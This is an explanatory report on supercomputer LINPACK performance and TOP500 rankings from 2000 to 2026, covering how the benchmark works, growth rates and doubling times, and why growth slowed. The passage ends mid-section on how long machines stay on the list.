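# Supercomputer performance since 2000, the exascale threshold and the concentration of computing capacity

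## What does the LINPACK benchmark measure?

A supercomputer links thousands of processors through a fast network to work on one calculation. Scientists use such machines to simulate the climate, nuclear reactors, molecules and galaxies. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a score, and it now publishes the ranking every June and November. The score comes from a single test, the LINPACK benchmark. In November 2026 LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations per second, some 445,000 times the speed of the leading machine in 2000. Over the same period technology companies began building very large data centres for artificial intelligence, most of which have never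 run the test. Comparing these data centres with supercomputers, or a machine from 2000 with one from 2026, depends on what a LINPACK score measures.

### Operations per second, and the size of the numbers

A floating-point operation, or flop, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. "Floating-point" refers to the storage format, in which the computer keeps a string of digits and a separate exponent that places the point, much as scientific notation does. Speed is measured in flops per second, written flop/s. A teraflop per second is 10^12 flop/s, a petaflop 10^15, an exaflop 10^18 and a zettaflop 10^21. In common usage, "exaflops" means exaflops per second. Scott Atchley, chief technical officer of the project that built the American machine Frontier, says in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* that if all 8 billion people on Earth did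 one sum per second, they would need four years to match one second of Frontier's work.

LINPACK scores count only operations on numbers stored in 64 bits. A flop count means little unless the number of bits, called the precision, is also given. With 64 bits a computer holds about 16 significant digits, so it stores pi as 3.141592653589793. With 16 bits it stores 3.140625, and in one common 8-bit format the nearest available value is 3.25. Shorter numbers take less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can do many more operations per second in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit, but with larger rounding errors. AI training tolerates these errors well, but long physical simulations often do not, because small errors can build up over millions of steps. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer hits new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) calls 64-bit arithmetic the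 international scientific standard for accuracy.

### Solving one very large set of equations

The machine has to solve a system of linear equations, as in school algebra but much larger. The system is written Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known coefficients, b is a list of n known numbers and x is the list of n unknowns. The coefficients are random, and the system is dense, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation.

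The equations 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 5y = 13 illustrate the method. The procedure first moves the equation with the largest coefficient on x to the top. This step, called pivoting, keeps rounding errors from growing. The procedure then subtracts half of that equation from the other one, which removes x and leaves −1.5y = −1.5. So y is 1, and substituting that into the top equation gives x = 2. With n unknowns, the machine repeats the elimination n − 1 times, each time on a table one row and one column smaller. The multipliers (here, one half) form a lower triangular table L, and the remaining coefficients form an upper triangular table U. The product of L and U is the coefficient table A with its rows reordered, so the method is called LU factorisation with partial pivoting.

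The number of operations follows from the procedure. Eliminating the first unknown changes about n² entries, and each change costs one multiplication and one subtraction. The second elimination changes about (n − 1)² entries, and so on down to one. Twice the sum of those squares is roughly (2/3)n³. Working back through the two triangular tables to find x adds about 2n². The score is therefore

speed in flop/s = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) ÷ run time in seconds.

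SCC23 Benchmarking's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student contest, includes the output of a small run with n = 102,144 that took 514.92 seconds. For these values, the formula gives 1,380 gigaflops (billions of flop/s), which matches the figure in the output.

TOP500's *Frontier* record lists n = 24,837,120 for the machine's best run, which reached 1.353 exaflops in 2024. A problem of that size takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, or 1.02 × 10^22. At 1.353 × 10^18 operations per second, the run would take about 7,550 seconds, or two hours and six minutes. The 2n² term adds less than a thousandth of a second. At the 1.102 exaflops of Frontier's first listed run, in 2022, a problem of the same size would have taken nearly 2.6 hours.

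Those two hours of arithmetic are useful only if the processors rarely wait for data, so much of the engineering goes into keeping them supplied. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard software, High Performance Linpack (HPL), spreads the table over a grid of processes and handles it in blocks of columns. For each block, a few processes factorise the columns, choose the pivot rows and broadcast the result to the other processes in their rows of the grid. All the processes then swap rows to match the pivots. Finally, each process updates its share of the remaining table, mostly by multiplying one large matrix by another.

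Processors handle matrix multiplication efficiently because they use each number they fetch many times. Multiplication takes up most of the run, so a LINPACK score can come close to the hardware's limit. The other three steps depend on the network, and they noticeably slow the run once the remaining matrix is small. In *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) timed each step on Aurora, an American machine built by Intel. Multiplication dominated the early part of the run, but later row swapping took longer and the speed fell.

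That is also why operators choose the largest n that fits in memory. Doubling n multiplies the data by four but the arithmetic by eight, so the processors have more computing to do during each transfer. Frontier's table, at eight bytes per entry, filled about 4.9 petabytes. Runs have therefore become longer as machines have grown. The figures in TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Fujitsu NWT, the fastest machine of 1993, imply a run of just under three minutes. Aurora's exascale run works out at about 4.4 hours.

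### What the rules forbid

Operators may rewrite the software, but TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* excludes fast matrix multiplication methods such as Strassen's, which takes on the order of n^2.81 operations instead of n³. The score is calculated as if the machine had performed (2/3)n³ operations, regardless of the actual number. A machine using Strassen's method would therefore finish sooner, and its score would include operations it had not performed.

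The same page excludes two other shortcuts, both of which have become more tempting with the rise of AI hardware. One is to solve the system in low precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy, which a separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows. The other is to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software with integer operations. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, explains that chip makers are adding low-precision multiplication units to meet demand from AI, and that a technique called the Ozaki scheme can use these units to compute 64-bit matrix products. Mukunoki's version runs on 8-bit floating-point units, which the ban on integer emulation does not name. However, the rules also require the (2/3)n³ operations to be double-precision, which on a plain reading excludes the 8-bit version too.

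The answer must also be correct, so the software substitutes the computed x back into the equations and divides the difference between Ax and b by the rounding error expected for numbers of that size and a problem of size n. The result should be around one or below. If it is very large, something went wrong and the run does not count.

### Measured speed and theoretical peak

The TOP500 lists two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the highest speed the machine achieved on LINPACK. Rpeak is the theoretical speed the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. LineShine, for example, has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, and its listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaflops works out to exactly 128 operations per core per cycle.

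A machine's efficiency is its Rmax divided by its Rpeak. The table gives the efficiency of the five exascale machines on the June 2026 list, based on TOP500 (2026) figures. The five were in the same order in November.

| Machine | Location | Rmax (exaflops) | Rpeak (exaflops) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| El Capitan | California, US | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
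| Frontier | Tennessee, US | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| Aurora | Illinois, US | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

LineShine has a higher measured speed than the American machine El Capitan but a lower theoretical peak, so a ranking by Rpeak would have kept El Capitan in first place. LineShine uses ordinary processors without accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do many operations in parallel), but this may not explain its efficiency, since JUPITER relies on Nvidia accelerators and is slightly more efficient.

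Aurora's low figure has at least two causes other than slow hardware. First, Goto and colleagues point out that Rpeak includes the 64-bit capacity of Aurora's central processors, which were mostly busy coordinating the accelerators and factorising columns during the run. Second, the record run used only 9,234 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes (a node is one self-contained computer within the machine), but the listed core count is an exact multiple of 10,624. This suggests that the listed Rpeak covers the whole machine, including the eighth of it that the run did not use. If so, efficiency on the nodes used would be nearer 59%.

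Rpeak is the less reliable of the two numbers. Between June and November 2024, Frontier's listed core count rose by 4% and its Rpeak by 20%. Most of that increase can't have come from new hardware, so the assumptions behind the calculation, such as the clock rate, presumably changed. Frontier's efficiency fell from 70% to 66% in the same months, although the machine had become faster. TOP500 warns that it calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate, and that processors can sometimes run faster than this. Efficiency percentages are useful for spotting large gaps between machines, but a difference of two or three points means very little.

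The phrase "peak performance" adds to the confusion because people use it for both measured and theoretical figures. When Frontier took first place in 2022, insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) described its measured 1.102 exaflops as peak performance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) gave a "theoretical peak performance" of 2 exaflops, and the TOP500's own Rpeak for the machine at that time was 1.686 exaflops. A reader that month could have taken any of these three figures for Frontier's peak, though the largest was nearly twice the smallest. The spread is even wider for AI chips because manufacturers often quote a peak for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

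### How a by-product became the standard

LINPACK began as a package of programs for solving linear equations. Its 1979 users' guide included an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own work would take. Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who introduced the benchmark, kept adding machines to the list, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to the TOP500's FAQ. A version with 1,000 equations followed, and then one that let the operator choose the number of equations, which is the version the TOP500 uses.

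The founders of the TOP500 list wanted to improve on the supercomputer statistics that the University of Mannheim had kept for seven years. They compiled the first edition for a small conference in Germany in June 1993, and a second that November because they were curious about what had changed. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), they decided to continue the list after comparing the two. The founders chose LINPACK because it was widely used and scores already existed for almost every important machine.

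Submission is voluntary, so an owner who sees no benefit in a ranking, or would rather keep a machine's size private, can stay off the list. A site or manufacturer runs the benchmark on its own machine and submits the result and configuration details through a web page. The organisers try to verify submissions but acknowledge that errors are bound to occur.

Critics have objected to the choice of a dense solver from the beginning, and the organisers concede much of their case. TOP500's *About* page says that no other realistic application runs at a higher fraction of a machine's peak, that politicians wrongly treat the rank as a measure of performance on all kinds of work, and that a computing centre should not choose a machine by it. LineShine, the world's fastest machine on LINPACK, is also the fastest on HPCG, a benchmark limited mostly by data movement, but it runs HPCG at 1% of its LINPACK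 speed.

The organisers keep LINPACK because, they argue, any other single benchmark would be just as specific and harder to run on every machine twice a year. Ranking by Rpeak would be simpler, but it would give high ranks to computers that do not work. The organisers have seen many new systems too unstable to finish a LINPACK run. Frontier's engineers used the benchmark to find faulty parts, because one slow processor holds back all the others. The test also remains usable as computers get faster, because the problem size n can grow with the machine. The same formula gave 124.5 gigaflops for the 140 processors of the Fujitsu NWT in 1993 and 2.198 exaflops for LineShine in 2026, almost 18 million times faster at this one task.

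## How fast has the top machine grown since 2000?

Sixteen machines have led the TOP500 since November 2000, when ASCI White, an IBM system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took first place with 4.9 teraflops. The table gives each leader's measured LINPACK speed (Rmax) when it first ranked No. 1, and any higher scores it reached while it led.

| Machine | Site | First list at No. 1 | Rmax on that list | Higher scores while No. 1 |
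|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White | Livermore, US | Nov 2000 | 4.938 teraflops | 7.226 (2001) |
| Earth Simulator | Yokohama, Japan | June 2002 | 35.86 teraflops | – |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore, US | Nov 2004 | 70.72 teraflops | 136.8 and 280.6 (2005), 478.2 (2007) |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos, US | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 1.10 (2008) |
| Jaguar | Oak Ridge, US | Nov 2009 | 1.759 petaflops | – |
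| Tianhe-1A | Tianjin, China | Nov 2010 | 2.566 petaflops | – |
| K computer | Kobe, Japan | June 2011 | 8.16 petaflops | 10.51 (2011) |
| Sequoia | Livermore, US | June 2012 | 16.32 petaflops | – |
| Titan | Oak Ridge, US | Nov 2012 | 17.59 petaflops | – |
| Tianhe-2 | Guangzhou, China | June 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | – |
| Sunway TaihuLight | Wuxi, China | June 2016 | 93.01 petaflops | – |
| Summit | Oak Ridge, US | June 2018 | 122.3 petaflops | 143.5 (2018), 148.6 (2019) |
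| Fugaku | Kobe, Japan | June 2020 | 415.5 petaflops | 442.0 (2020) |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | June 2022 | 1.102 exaflops | 1.194 (2023), 1.206 (2024) |
| El Capitan | Livermore, US | Nov 2024 | 1.742 exaflops | 1.809 (2025) |
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | – |

Most of these figures come from TOP500's register of past leaders, which has no scores for TaihuLight, Fugaku or Frontier. An independent site, *Fastest supercomputer by year*, fills most of those gaps, and Fugaku's debut score comes from a Saylor Academy course page. The sources conflict on two dates. The register shows Fugaku leading until June 2022, but Frontier took first place on that month's list, so Fugaku last led in November 2021. Parallel.ru (2000), a Russian copy of the list, puts ASCI White's score under a June 2000 heading, but the register still shows an older Intel machine, ASCI Red,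 in first place that month.

The right-hand column includes both gains from enlarging a machine and gains from using the same hardware better. BlueGene/L's score doubled twice in 2005 because IBM twice doubled the size of the machine. The K computer's first score came from an unfinished system with 548,352 of its eventual 705,024 cores. ASCI White, however, gained 46% in seven months with the same 8,192 processors, so its gain must have come from better use of the hardware.

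### Annual growth and doubling time

Suppose the leading machine has speed P₁ at the start of a period and the leading machine t years later has speed P₂. If growth had been steady, the speed would have been multiplied every year by

g = (P₂ ÷ P₁)^(1/t)

and would have doubled every

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(P₂ ÷ P₁) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. From ASCI White in November 2000 to LineShine in November 2026, t is 26 and the ratio is 2,198,400 ÷ 4.938, or about 445,000. The 26th root of 445,000 is 1.65, so the leading speed grew by 65% a year on average. The logarithm of 445,000 is 13.0, which gives a doubling time of 26 × 0.693 ÷ 13.0, or about 1.4 years.

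That average hides a large change, which appears when the same formulas are applied to shorter periods.

| Period | Machines | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2000 – Nov 2026 | ASCI White to LineShine | 445,000-fold | ×1.65 | 1.4 years |
| Nov 2000 – Nov 2012 | ASCI White to Titan | 3,560-fold | ×1.98 | 1.0 years |
| Nov 2012 – Nov 2026 | Titan to LineShine | 125-fold | ×1.41 | 2.0 years |
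| June 2022 – Nov 2026 | Frontier to LineShine | 2.0-fold | ×1.17 | 4.4 years |

Up to Titan, the top machine's speed doubled about once a year. Since then it has doubled about every two years, and the one doubling since Frontier's debut took more than four years.

### How much depends on the end points

The leading score rises in jumps, so these growth rates depend on whether the measurement starts just before or just after one. The Earth Simulator raised the score almost fivefold on a single list, a leap that TOP500 calls unparalleled in the history of the ranking. The leading score then did not change for more than two years. Tianhe-2's score remained the highest for three years.

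Over 26 years, the choice of starting date changes the total growth a lot but hardly affects the annual rate, so the annual rate is the safer number to quote. Total growth is 924,000-fold from June 2000, when ASCI Red still led with 2.379 teraflops, and 304,000-fold from June 2001, after ASCI White's improvement. The corresponding annual factors are 1.68 and 1.64, very close to the 1.65 for November 2000.

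Titan is also a somewhat arbitrary place to divide the series. Dividing it at Roadrunner's debut in 2008 gives annual growth factors of 2.0 before and 1.5 after, and dividing it at TaihuLight's in 2016 gives 1.9 and 1.35. Growth is slower in the later part whichever machine marks the boundary, so the slowdown does not depend on that choice, though its date is much harder to determine from this series.

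The doubling time since Frontier, 4.4 years, depends heavily on the starting point. Frontier was 2.5 times as fast as Fugaku, and a count that begins with Frontier leaves out that jump. Starting one list earlier, in November 2021, gives growth by a factor of 1.38 a year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. The end point matters less. Measuring from Frontier only to LineShine's debut in June 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.0 years, because it leaves out the next five months, when nothing changed at the top.

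One way around this problem is to compare periods of equal length. Nine lists after Frontier's debut, the leading score had grown 2.0-fold. Nine lists after the Earth Simulator's debut, which was an even bigger jump than Frontier's, it had grown 7.8-fold. The slowest earlier period of that length since 2000 began with Tianhe-2 in June 2013 and brought 2.7-fold growth. Growth at the top has therefore been unusually slow over the last four years, even allowing for the late start. But the comparison rests on very few machines. A single submission of about 3 exaflops would have brought growth in the recent period level with growth after Tianhe-2.

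### The sum and the 500th place

Two other series from the same list depend less on individual machines. They are the combined speed of all 500 systems, usually called the sum, and the speed of the 500th system, which is the minimum needed to make the list. In November 2026 the sum was 19.57 exaflops and the 500th system ran at 2.857 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

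KurzweilAI's *TOP500 List of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Released* (2002) puts the combined performance of the listed systems at 222 teraflops in June 2002. The TOP500 (2014) release puts it at 223 petaflops in June 2013, an almost exactly thousandfold increase in 11 years. According to the same release, the performance of the 500th-ranked system grew 90% a year between 1994 and 2008, and 55% a year after that. The later rates in the table are calculated from the scores on individual lists.

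| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all 500 | June 2002 – June 2013 | ×1.87 | 1.1 years |
| Sum of all 500 | June 2013 – Nov 2026 | ×1.40 | 2.1 years |
| 500th place | 1994 – 2008 | ×1.90 | 1.1 years |
| 500th place | 2008 – 2014 | ×1.55 | 1.6 years |
| 500th place | June 2014 – June 2018 | ×1.52 | 1.7 years |
| 500th place | June 2018 – Nov 2026 | ×1.18 | 4.2 years |

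The two growth rates of the list's combined performance are close to those of the leading machine before and after Titan, which is some evidence that the leader's slowdown is not just the result of a few procurement decisions. If combined performance had kept growing at its old rate after June 2013, it would now be around 1,000 exaflops, about fifty times the actual figure. If the performance of the 500th machine had kept growing by 90% a year after June 2014, getting onto the list would now take nearly 390 petaflops, which only about ten machines on the list reach.

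The sum doesn't grow perfectly smoothly either. It rose by 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops, and LineShine accounted for well over half of the increase. It rose by 4.4% over the next five months. Growth rates measured over one or two lists are a poor guide to the trend in any of the three series.

### When growth slowed

The TOP500's compilers date the slowdown in growth differently for the 500th-place machine and for the list as a whole. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) marks breaks in June 2008 and June 2013. In a talk a year later, reported by The Next Platform (2019), Erich Strohmaier, one of the compilers, linked the first break to the 500th-place machine and the second to the combined performance of all 500. He called the change "a real clean break", with a steady exponential rate before and after it. The Next Platform adds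 that the top machine's growth had also begun to slow, though this was harder to see.

The two breaks are five years apart partly because a few very large machines make up much of the sum. According to the TOP500 release of 2014, new ones kept arriving until June 2013 and made up for slower growth lower down the list. When they stopped arriving, the sum's growth slowed too. The later discussion of causes covers why buyers at the two ends of the list behaved so differently.

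Strohmaier's 2018 slides also show growth rates at which a thousandfold increase takes 11, 15 and 20 years. The 11-year rate matches the sum's growth before June 2013, and the 20-year rate is close to its growth since, at which a thousandfold increase would take nearly 21 years. The 15-year rate is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how quickly chips improve. Feldman (2017) also compared the sum with Moore's law, in *TOP500 Meanderings* on the TOP500's own site, and wrote that it had historically grown faster because buyers were getting better chips and putting more of them into each machine, but that since "2013 or thereabouts" it had grown more slowly than Moore's law.

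Strohmaier seems to think that growth has slowed further since then. *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (Shah, 2024) reports that he told a conference in May 2024 that growth had been slowing since 2017 and that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop system by 2030. The sum gives little support for the 2017 date, since it grew by a factor of 1.40 a year from June 2013 to June 2018 and by 1.39 a year from then to November 2026.

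Growth at the 500th place, by contrast, has slowed since June 2018. Until then it had roughly kept to the rate it settled into after 2008, and 716 teraflops was enough to get onto the list. The entry score has since only quadrupled, growing 18% a year. The choice of end points doesn't explain the slowdown. *Exponential Technologies*, a set of slides by another compiler, Horst Simon (2025), puts the 500th place at 2.31 petaflops, apparently in November 2024, which implies growth of 20% a year from June 2018 to that date and 11% a year afterwards. There seems to have been a second break in this series, probably around 2018 or shortly after, that was at least as sharp as the first.

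The list's total performance is growing at 40% a year and the score needed to enter it at 18%, so the gap between the average machine and the last-ranked one has widened. The average machine was 3.4 times as fast as the last-ranked one in June 2018 and is now almost 14 times as fast. The main slowdown for the list as a whole came in 2013, and growth has been fairly steady since, but universities and companies with machines near the bottom of the list saw the main slowdown after 2018.

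At the list's presentation in November 2025, Strohmaier said that growth had "tremendously slowed down compared to what it used to be" (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*). He added that the list's compilers had no proof of the reason. It is too early to say whether the weak growth at the top since 2022 amounts to another break, because a break can be hard to see at first. In 2008 the 500th-ranked machine fell only slightly short of its expected score, and the slowdown became obvious over the following years.

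Turnover has fallen. The machine in last place in June 2014 had ranked 384th six months earlier, which the compilers described as the lowest turnover in two decades. The machine in last place in June 2026 had ranked 475th on the previous list. The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new machines on the November 2025 list and considered it a weak one. The November 2026 list had 27, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". The entry score still rose by 7.3% in the five months to November 2026, an annual rate of about 18%, which equals its average since 2018.

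## What drove the growth, and why did it slow?

A machine's LINPACK speed is its number of processor cores multiplied by the average speed of each core. A core is the part of a chip that runs a stream of instructions. ASCI White had 8,192 cores in 2000, averaging 0.6 gigaflops each, and LineShine has 13,789,440, averaging 159 gigaflops. The number of cores grew about 1,680-fold and the average speed per core about 265-fold, which multiply to give the 445,000-fold growth in LINPACK speed since 2000.

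The two machines suit this comparison because neither uses accelerators. ASCI White's IBM Power3 chips had one core each, ran at 375 million cycles per second and could complete four operations per cycle. LineShine's LX2 chips have 304 cores each (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*), so the machine must contain 45,360 chips. These details make it possible to split the growth into five factors.

| Factor | ASCI White | LineShine | Growth |
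|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 8,192 | 45,360 | ×5.5 |
| Cores per chip | 1 | 304 | ×304 |
| Clock rate (billion cycles per second) | 0.375 | 1.55 | ×4.1 |
| Maximum operations per core per cycle | 4 | 128 | ×32 |
| Share of theoretical peak achieved | 40% | 80% | ×2.0 |

Very little of the growth came from using more chips. A single LX2 is about 80,000 times as fast on LINPACK as a Power3, mostly because it has far more cores and each core does far more in a cycle. The last row slightly exaggerates the progress because ASCI White's first run was poor, and its improved 2001 score was 59% of peak.

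Other leaders without accelerators show when each factor mattered.

| Machine | Year of score | Chips | Cores | Gigaflops per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White | 2000 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.6 |
| K computer | 2011 | 88,128 | 705,024 | 14.9 |
| Sequoia | 2012 | 98,304 | 1,572,864 | 10.4 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 158,976 | 7,630,848 | 57.9 |
| LineShine | 2026 | 45,360 | 13,789,440 | 159.4 |

From ASCI White to Sequoia, the number of cores grew by 57% a year and the speed per core by 28%. From Sequoia to LineShine, the rates were 16% and 21%. On these figures, more than four-fifths of the slowdown came from adding cores more slowly. But Sequoia used unusually many small, slow cores, and dividing the period at the K computer instead lowers that share to about three-fifths.

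Core counts are much harder to interpret for machines with accelerators. The TOP500 adds the cores of the central processors to the larger processing blocks inside each GPU, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) explains. Each block contains dozens of arithmetic units that work in step. In JUPITER, every Nvidia chip combines 72 ordinary cores with 132 GPU blocks, and the listed total of 4,801,344 is exactly 23,536 times their sum. In its marketing, Nvidia counts 128 "CUDA cores" in each block, which would give JUPITER about 400 million cores. El Capitan and LineShine both average 159 gigaflops per listed core, but most of El Capitan's "cores" are GPU blocks, while LineShine's are complete general-purpose processors. Speed per watt is a better basis for comparing machines of different designs.

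### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors a dollar could buy was doubling every 12 months. He revised the period to 24 months in 1975, and *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) traces the popular figure of 18 months to the average of the two. Moore's law describes the number and cost of transistors, but more transistors don't automatically make a computer faster. For about thirty years, chips also became faster without running hotter as their transistors shrank, a trend called Dennard scaling.

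Robert Dennard described it in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches each second. Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4. C and V both fall by 1.4, and the shorter distances allow f to rise by 1.4. Power per transistor then falls by 1.4², which is about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many, runs 1.4 times as fast and produces the same heat. Performance per watt rises 2.8-fold.

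The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors leak current even when off, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower their switching voltage. With V fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre. *Thermodynamic Computing* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, when cooling began to dominate the cost and performance of systems. Chip makers stopped raising the clock rate. If V and f both stay the same, each shrink improves performance per watt by a factor of only 1.4.

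Among the leading machines, Sequoia's processors ran at 1.6 billion cycles per second in 2012, slightly faster than LineShine's do now. LineShine's cores are still fifteen times as fast as Sequoia's, entirely because they do more operations in each cycle.

Moore's law continued, so designers used the extra transistors for parallel hardware. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a review of computing for climate science, calls the result "slower arithmetic, but more of it". *BACKUS* (2019), a paper on simulation software, describes 25 years in which nearly all growth came from running a single stream of instructions faster, followed by a turn to new kinds of chip and new ways of programming them.

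Slower arithmetic is a loss for some users. A climate model must finish one step of simulated time before it starts the next, so extra cores cannot shorten the sequence. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* cites an analysis in which a global model detailed enough to represent clouds might need a whole exascale machine to simulate one year per day. LINPACK is affected much less, because multiplying very large matrices splits easily among millions of cores. The benchmark has therefore probably understated how much the end of Dennard scaling hurt scientists.

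### Accelerators and speed per watt

Accelerators take the same idea further. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units and uses less of its area and power to manage instructions than an ordinary processor. TOP500 counted 149 systems with accelerators in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020), 255 in November 2025 and 277 in June 2026. ServerNews reports 291, or 58.2% of the list, in November 2026. These systems are also larger than average. In November 2025 they had 86.2% of the list's theoretical peak speed, according to The Next Platform.

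The next table gives the listed power of several No. 1 systems and their speed per watt. Frontier and El Capitan appear with their latest scores. The power figures for Sequoia and Titan come from slides, TOP500 (2018), and the others come from the June 2026 list.

| Machine | First list at No. 1 | Rmax (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | June 2012 | 17.2 | 7.89 | 2.2 |
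| Titan | Nov 2012 | 17.6 | 8.21 | 2.1 |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 442 | 29.90 | 14.8 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1,353 | 24.61 | 55.0 |
| El Capitan | Nov 2024 | 1,809 | 29.69 | 60.9 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 | 42.22 | 52.1 |

Titan and Sequoia were almost equally efficient, although only Titan had accelerators (Nvidia GPUs). The advantage of accelerators became obvious later. In November 2020, Fugaku, which led the list, ran at under 15 gigaflops per watt, while the most efficient listed machine, a much smaller Nvidia system, reached 26.2. All ten of the most efficient machines in June 2026 used accelerators, and the best of them, KAIROS in Toulouse, reached 73.3. KAIROS is very small, though, and TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems of the same type get bigger.

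LineShine is an exception. Export controls kept its builders from using American GPUs, as 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, but the machine is nearly as efficient as Frontier. Its LX2 cores contain vector and matrix units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, much as a GPU does, so the difference between a processor and an accelerator is partly one of labelling.

From Titan to LineShine, speed grew 125-fold because speed per watt rose 24-fold and power draw rose 5.1-fold. Efficiency grew by 26% a year and power draw by 12%. Efficiency has contributed much less recently. LineShine is 62% faster than Frontier but draws 72% more power, so its lead comes entirely from using more electricity. El Capitan is only 11% more efficient than Frontier.

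### How much of the slowdown comes from chips?

Strohmaier blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling when he presented the June 2019 list, The Next Platform reported. His explanation has more data behind it than any other proposed. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025) gives the older expectation that performance per watt would double every 18 months. That rate would have produced a 256-fold improvement over the 12 years between Titan and El Capitan, but the actual improvement was 28-fold. At the old rate, a machine drawing as much power as El Capitan would have reached about 16 exaflops.

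Dennard scaling ended around 2005, but growth slowed only in 2008 for the 500th-ranked machine and in 2013 for the list as a whole. Buyers may have delayed the slowdown by first using more chips to make up for weaker ones. Consistent with this, the number of chips in the leading machine rose 12-fold between ASCI White and Sequoia.

That strategy requires more electricity and more money with every new machine. Each LineShine core, with its share of the memory and network, draws about 3.1 watts, compared with 5.0 on Sequoia. Power per core has fallen by less than 40% in 14 years. Nearly every large increase in the number of cores has therefore required more power, so the slower growth in cores and the slower growth in efficiency are largely the same problem.

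This probably also explains why the two ends of the list slowed at different times. A national laboratory with a special government programme could postpone the slowdown for a few years by paying for a machine several times larger than its last one, along with the building and power supply it needed. A university department or an engineering company usually had a fixed budget and machine room, so its next system improved only as fast as the chips did. No one has tested this explanation against the spending of individual sites, but it fits the order in which the two ends slowed.

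The 2008 recession is another possible explanation for the first break. However, The Next Platform pointed out that the slower growth continued long after the recession ended. A temporary shortage of money might have made the break sharper, but it can't explain 18 years of slower growth.

### Are power and public budgets the real limits?

The limit on supercomputers' power use has never been fixed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing Efficiency Lags Performance Gains* (2023) reports that the world's fastest machine once needed only a couple of megawatts. Planners of the first exascale systems aimed for about 20 megawatts, and Aurora and LineShine now draw around 40. A site can get more power if someone is willing to pay for it, so the power limit is partly a budget limit.

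Morgan (2026) argues in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* that supercomputer performance has fallen behind a doubling every two years because of budgets "much more than" technology. *Modest HPC Centers* estimated in November 2025 that the largest machine would already need a theoretical peak of about 8 exaflops to be on that trend, while El Capitan's is 2.8. An 8-exaflop machine built from El Capitan's parts would need nearly three times as much hardware and draw about 84 megawatts. At an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $59 million a year before cooling.

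So it is technically possible to build such a machine, and Morgan is right that money would solve the problem. But Morgan's evidence is a chart of performance against Moore's law, which would show the same gap whether budgets were tight or chips improved less than expected. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) takes the opposite position and calls the growth of LINPACK scores "purely driven by technology", but it treats this as a premise.

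Deciding between these explanations would require the inflation-adjusted price of each machine, and the TOP500 does not record prices. The best indirect evidence is the growth of AI data centres, whose owners buy chips of the same generations in much larger numbers. Chip physics made expansion expensive but did not prevent it, and governments chose to pay for less of it than AI companies did. Flat budgets may therefore explain why public machines have not grown faster, but without a spending series nobody can say how flat the budgets were, or whether they changed around 2008 or 2013. They could have been flat for decades and become a problem only when chips began improving more slowly.

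### Machines stay on the list longer

Owners now replace their machines much less often. The rate of replacement gives a rough measure of how long a machine stays on the list. If N new systems arrive on every list and the lists are six months apart, the average stay in a steady state is

500 ÷ N × 0.5 years.

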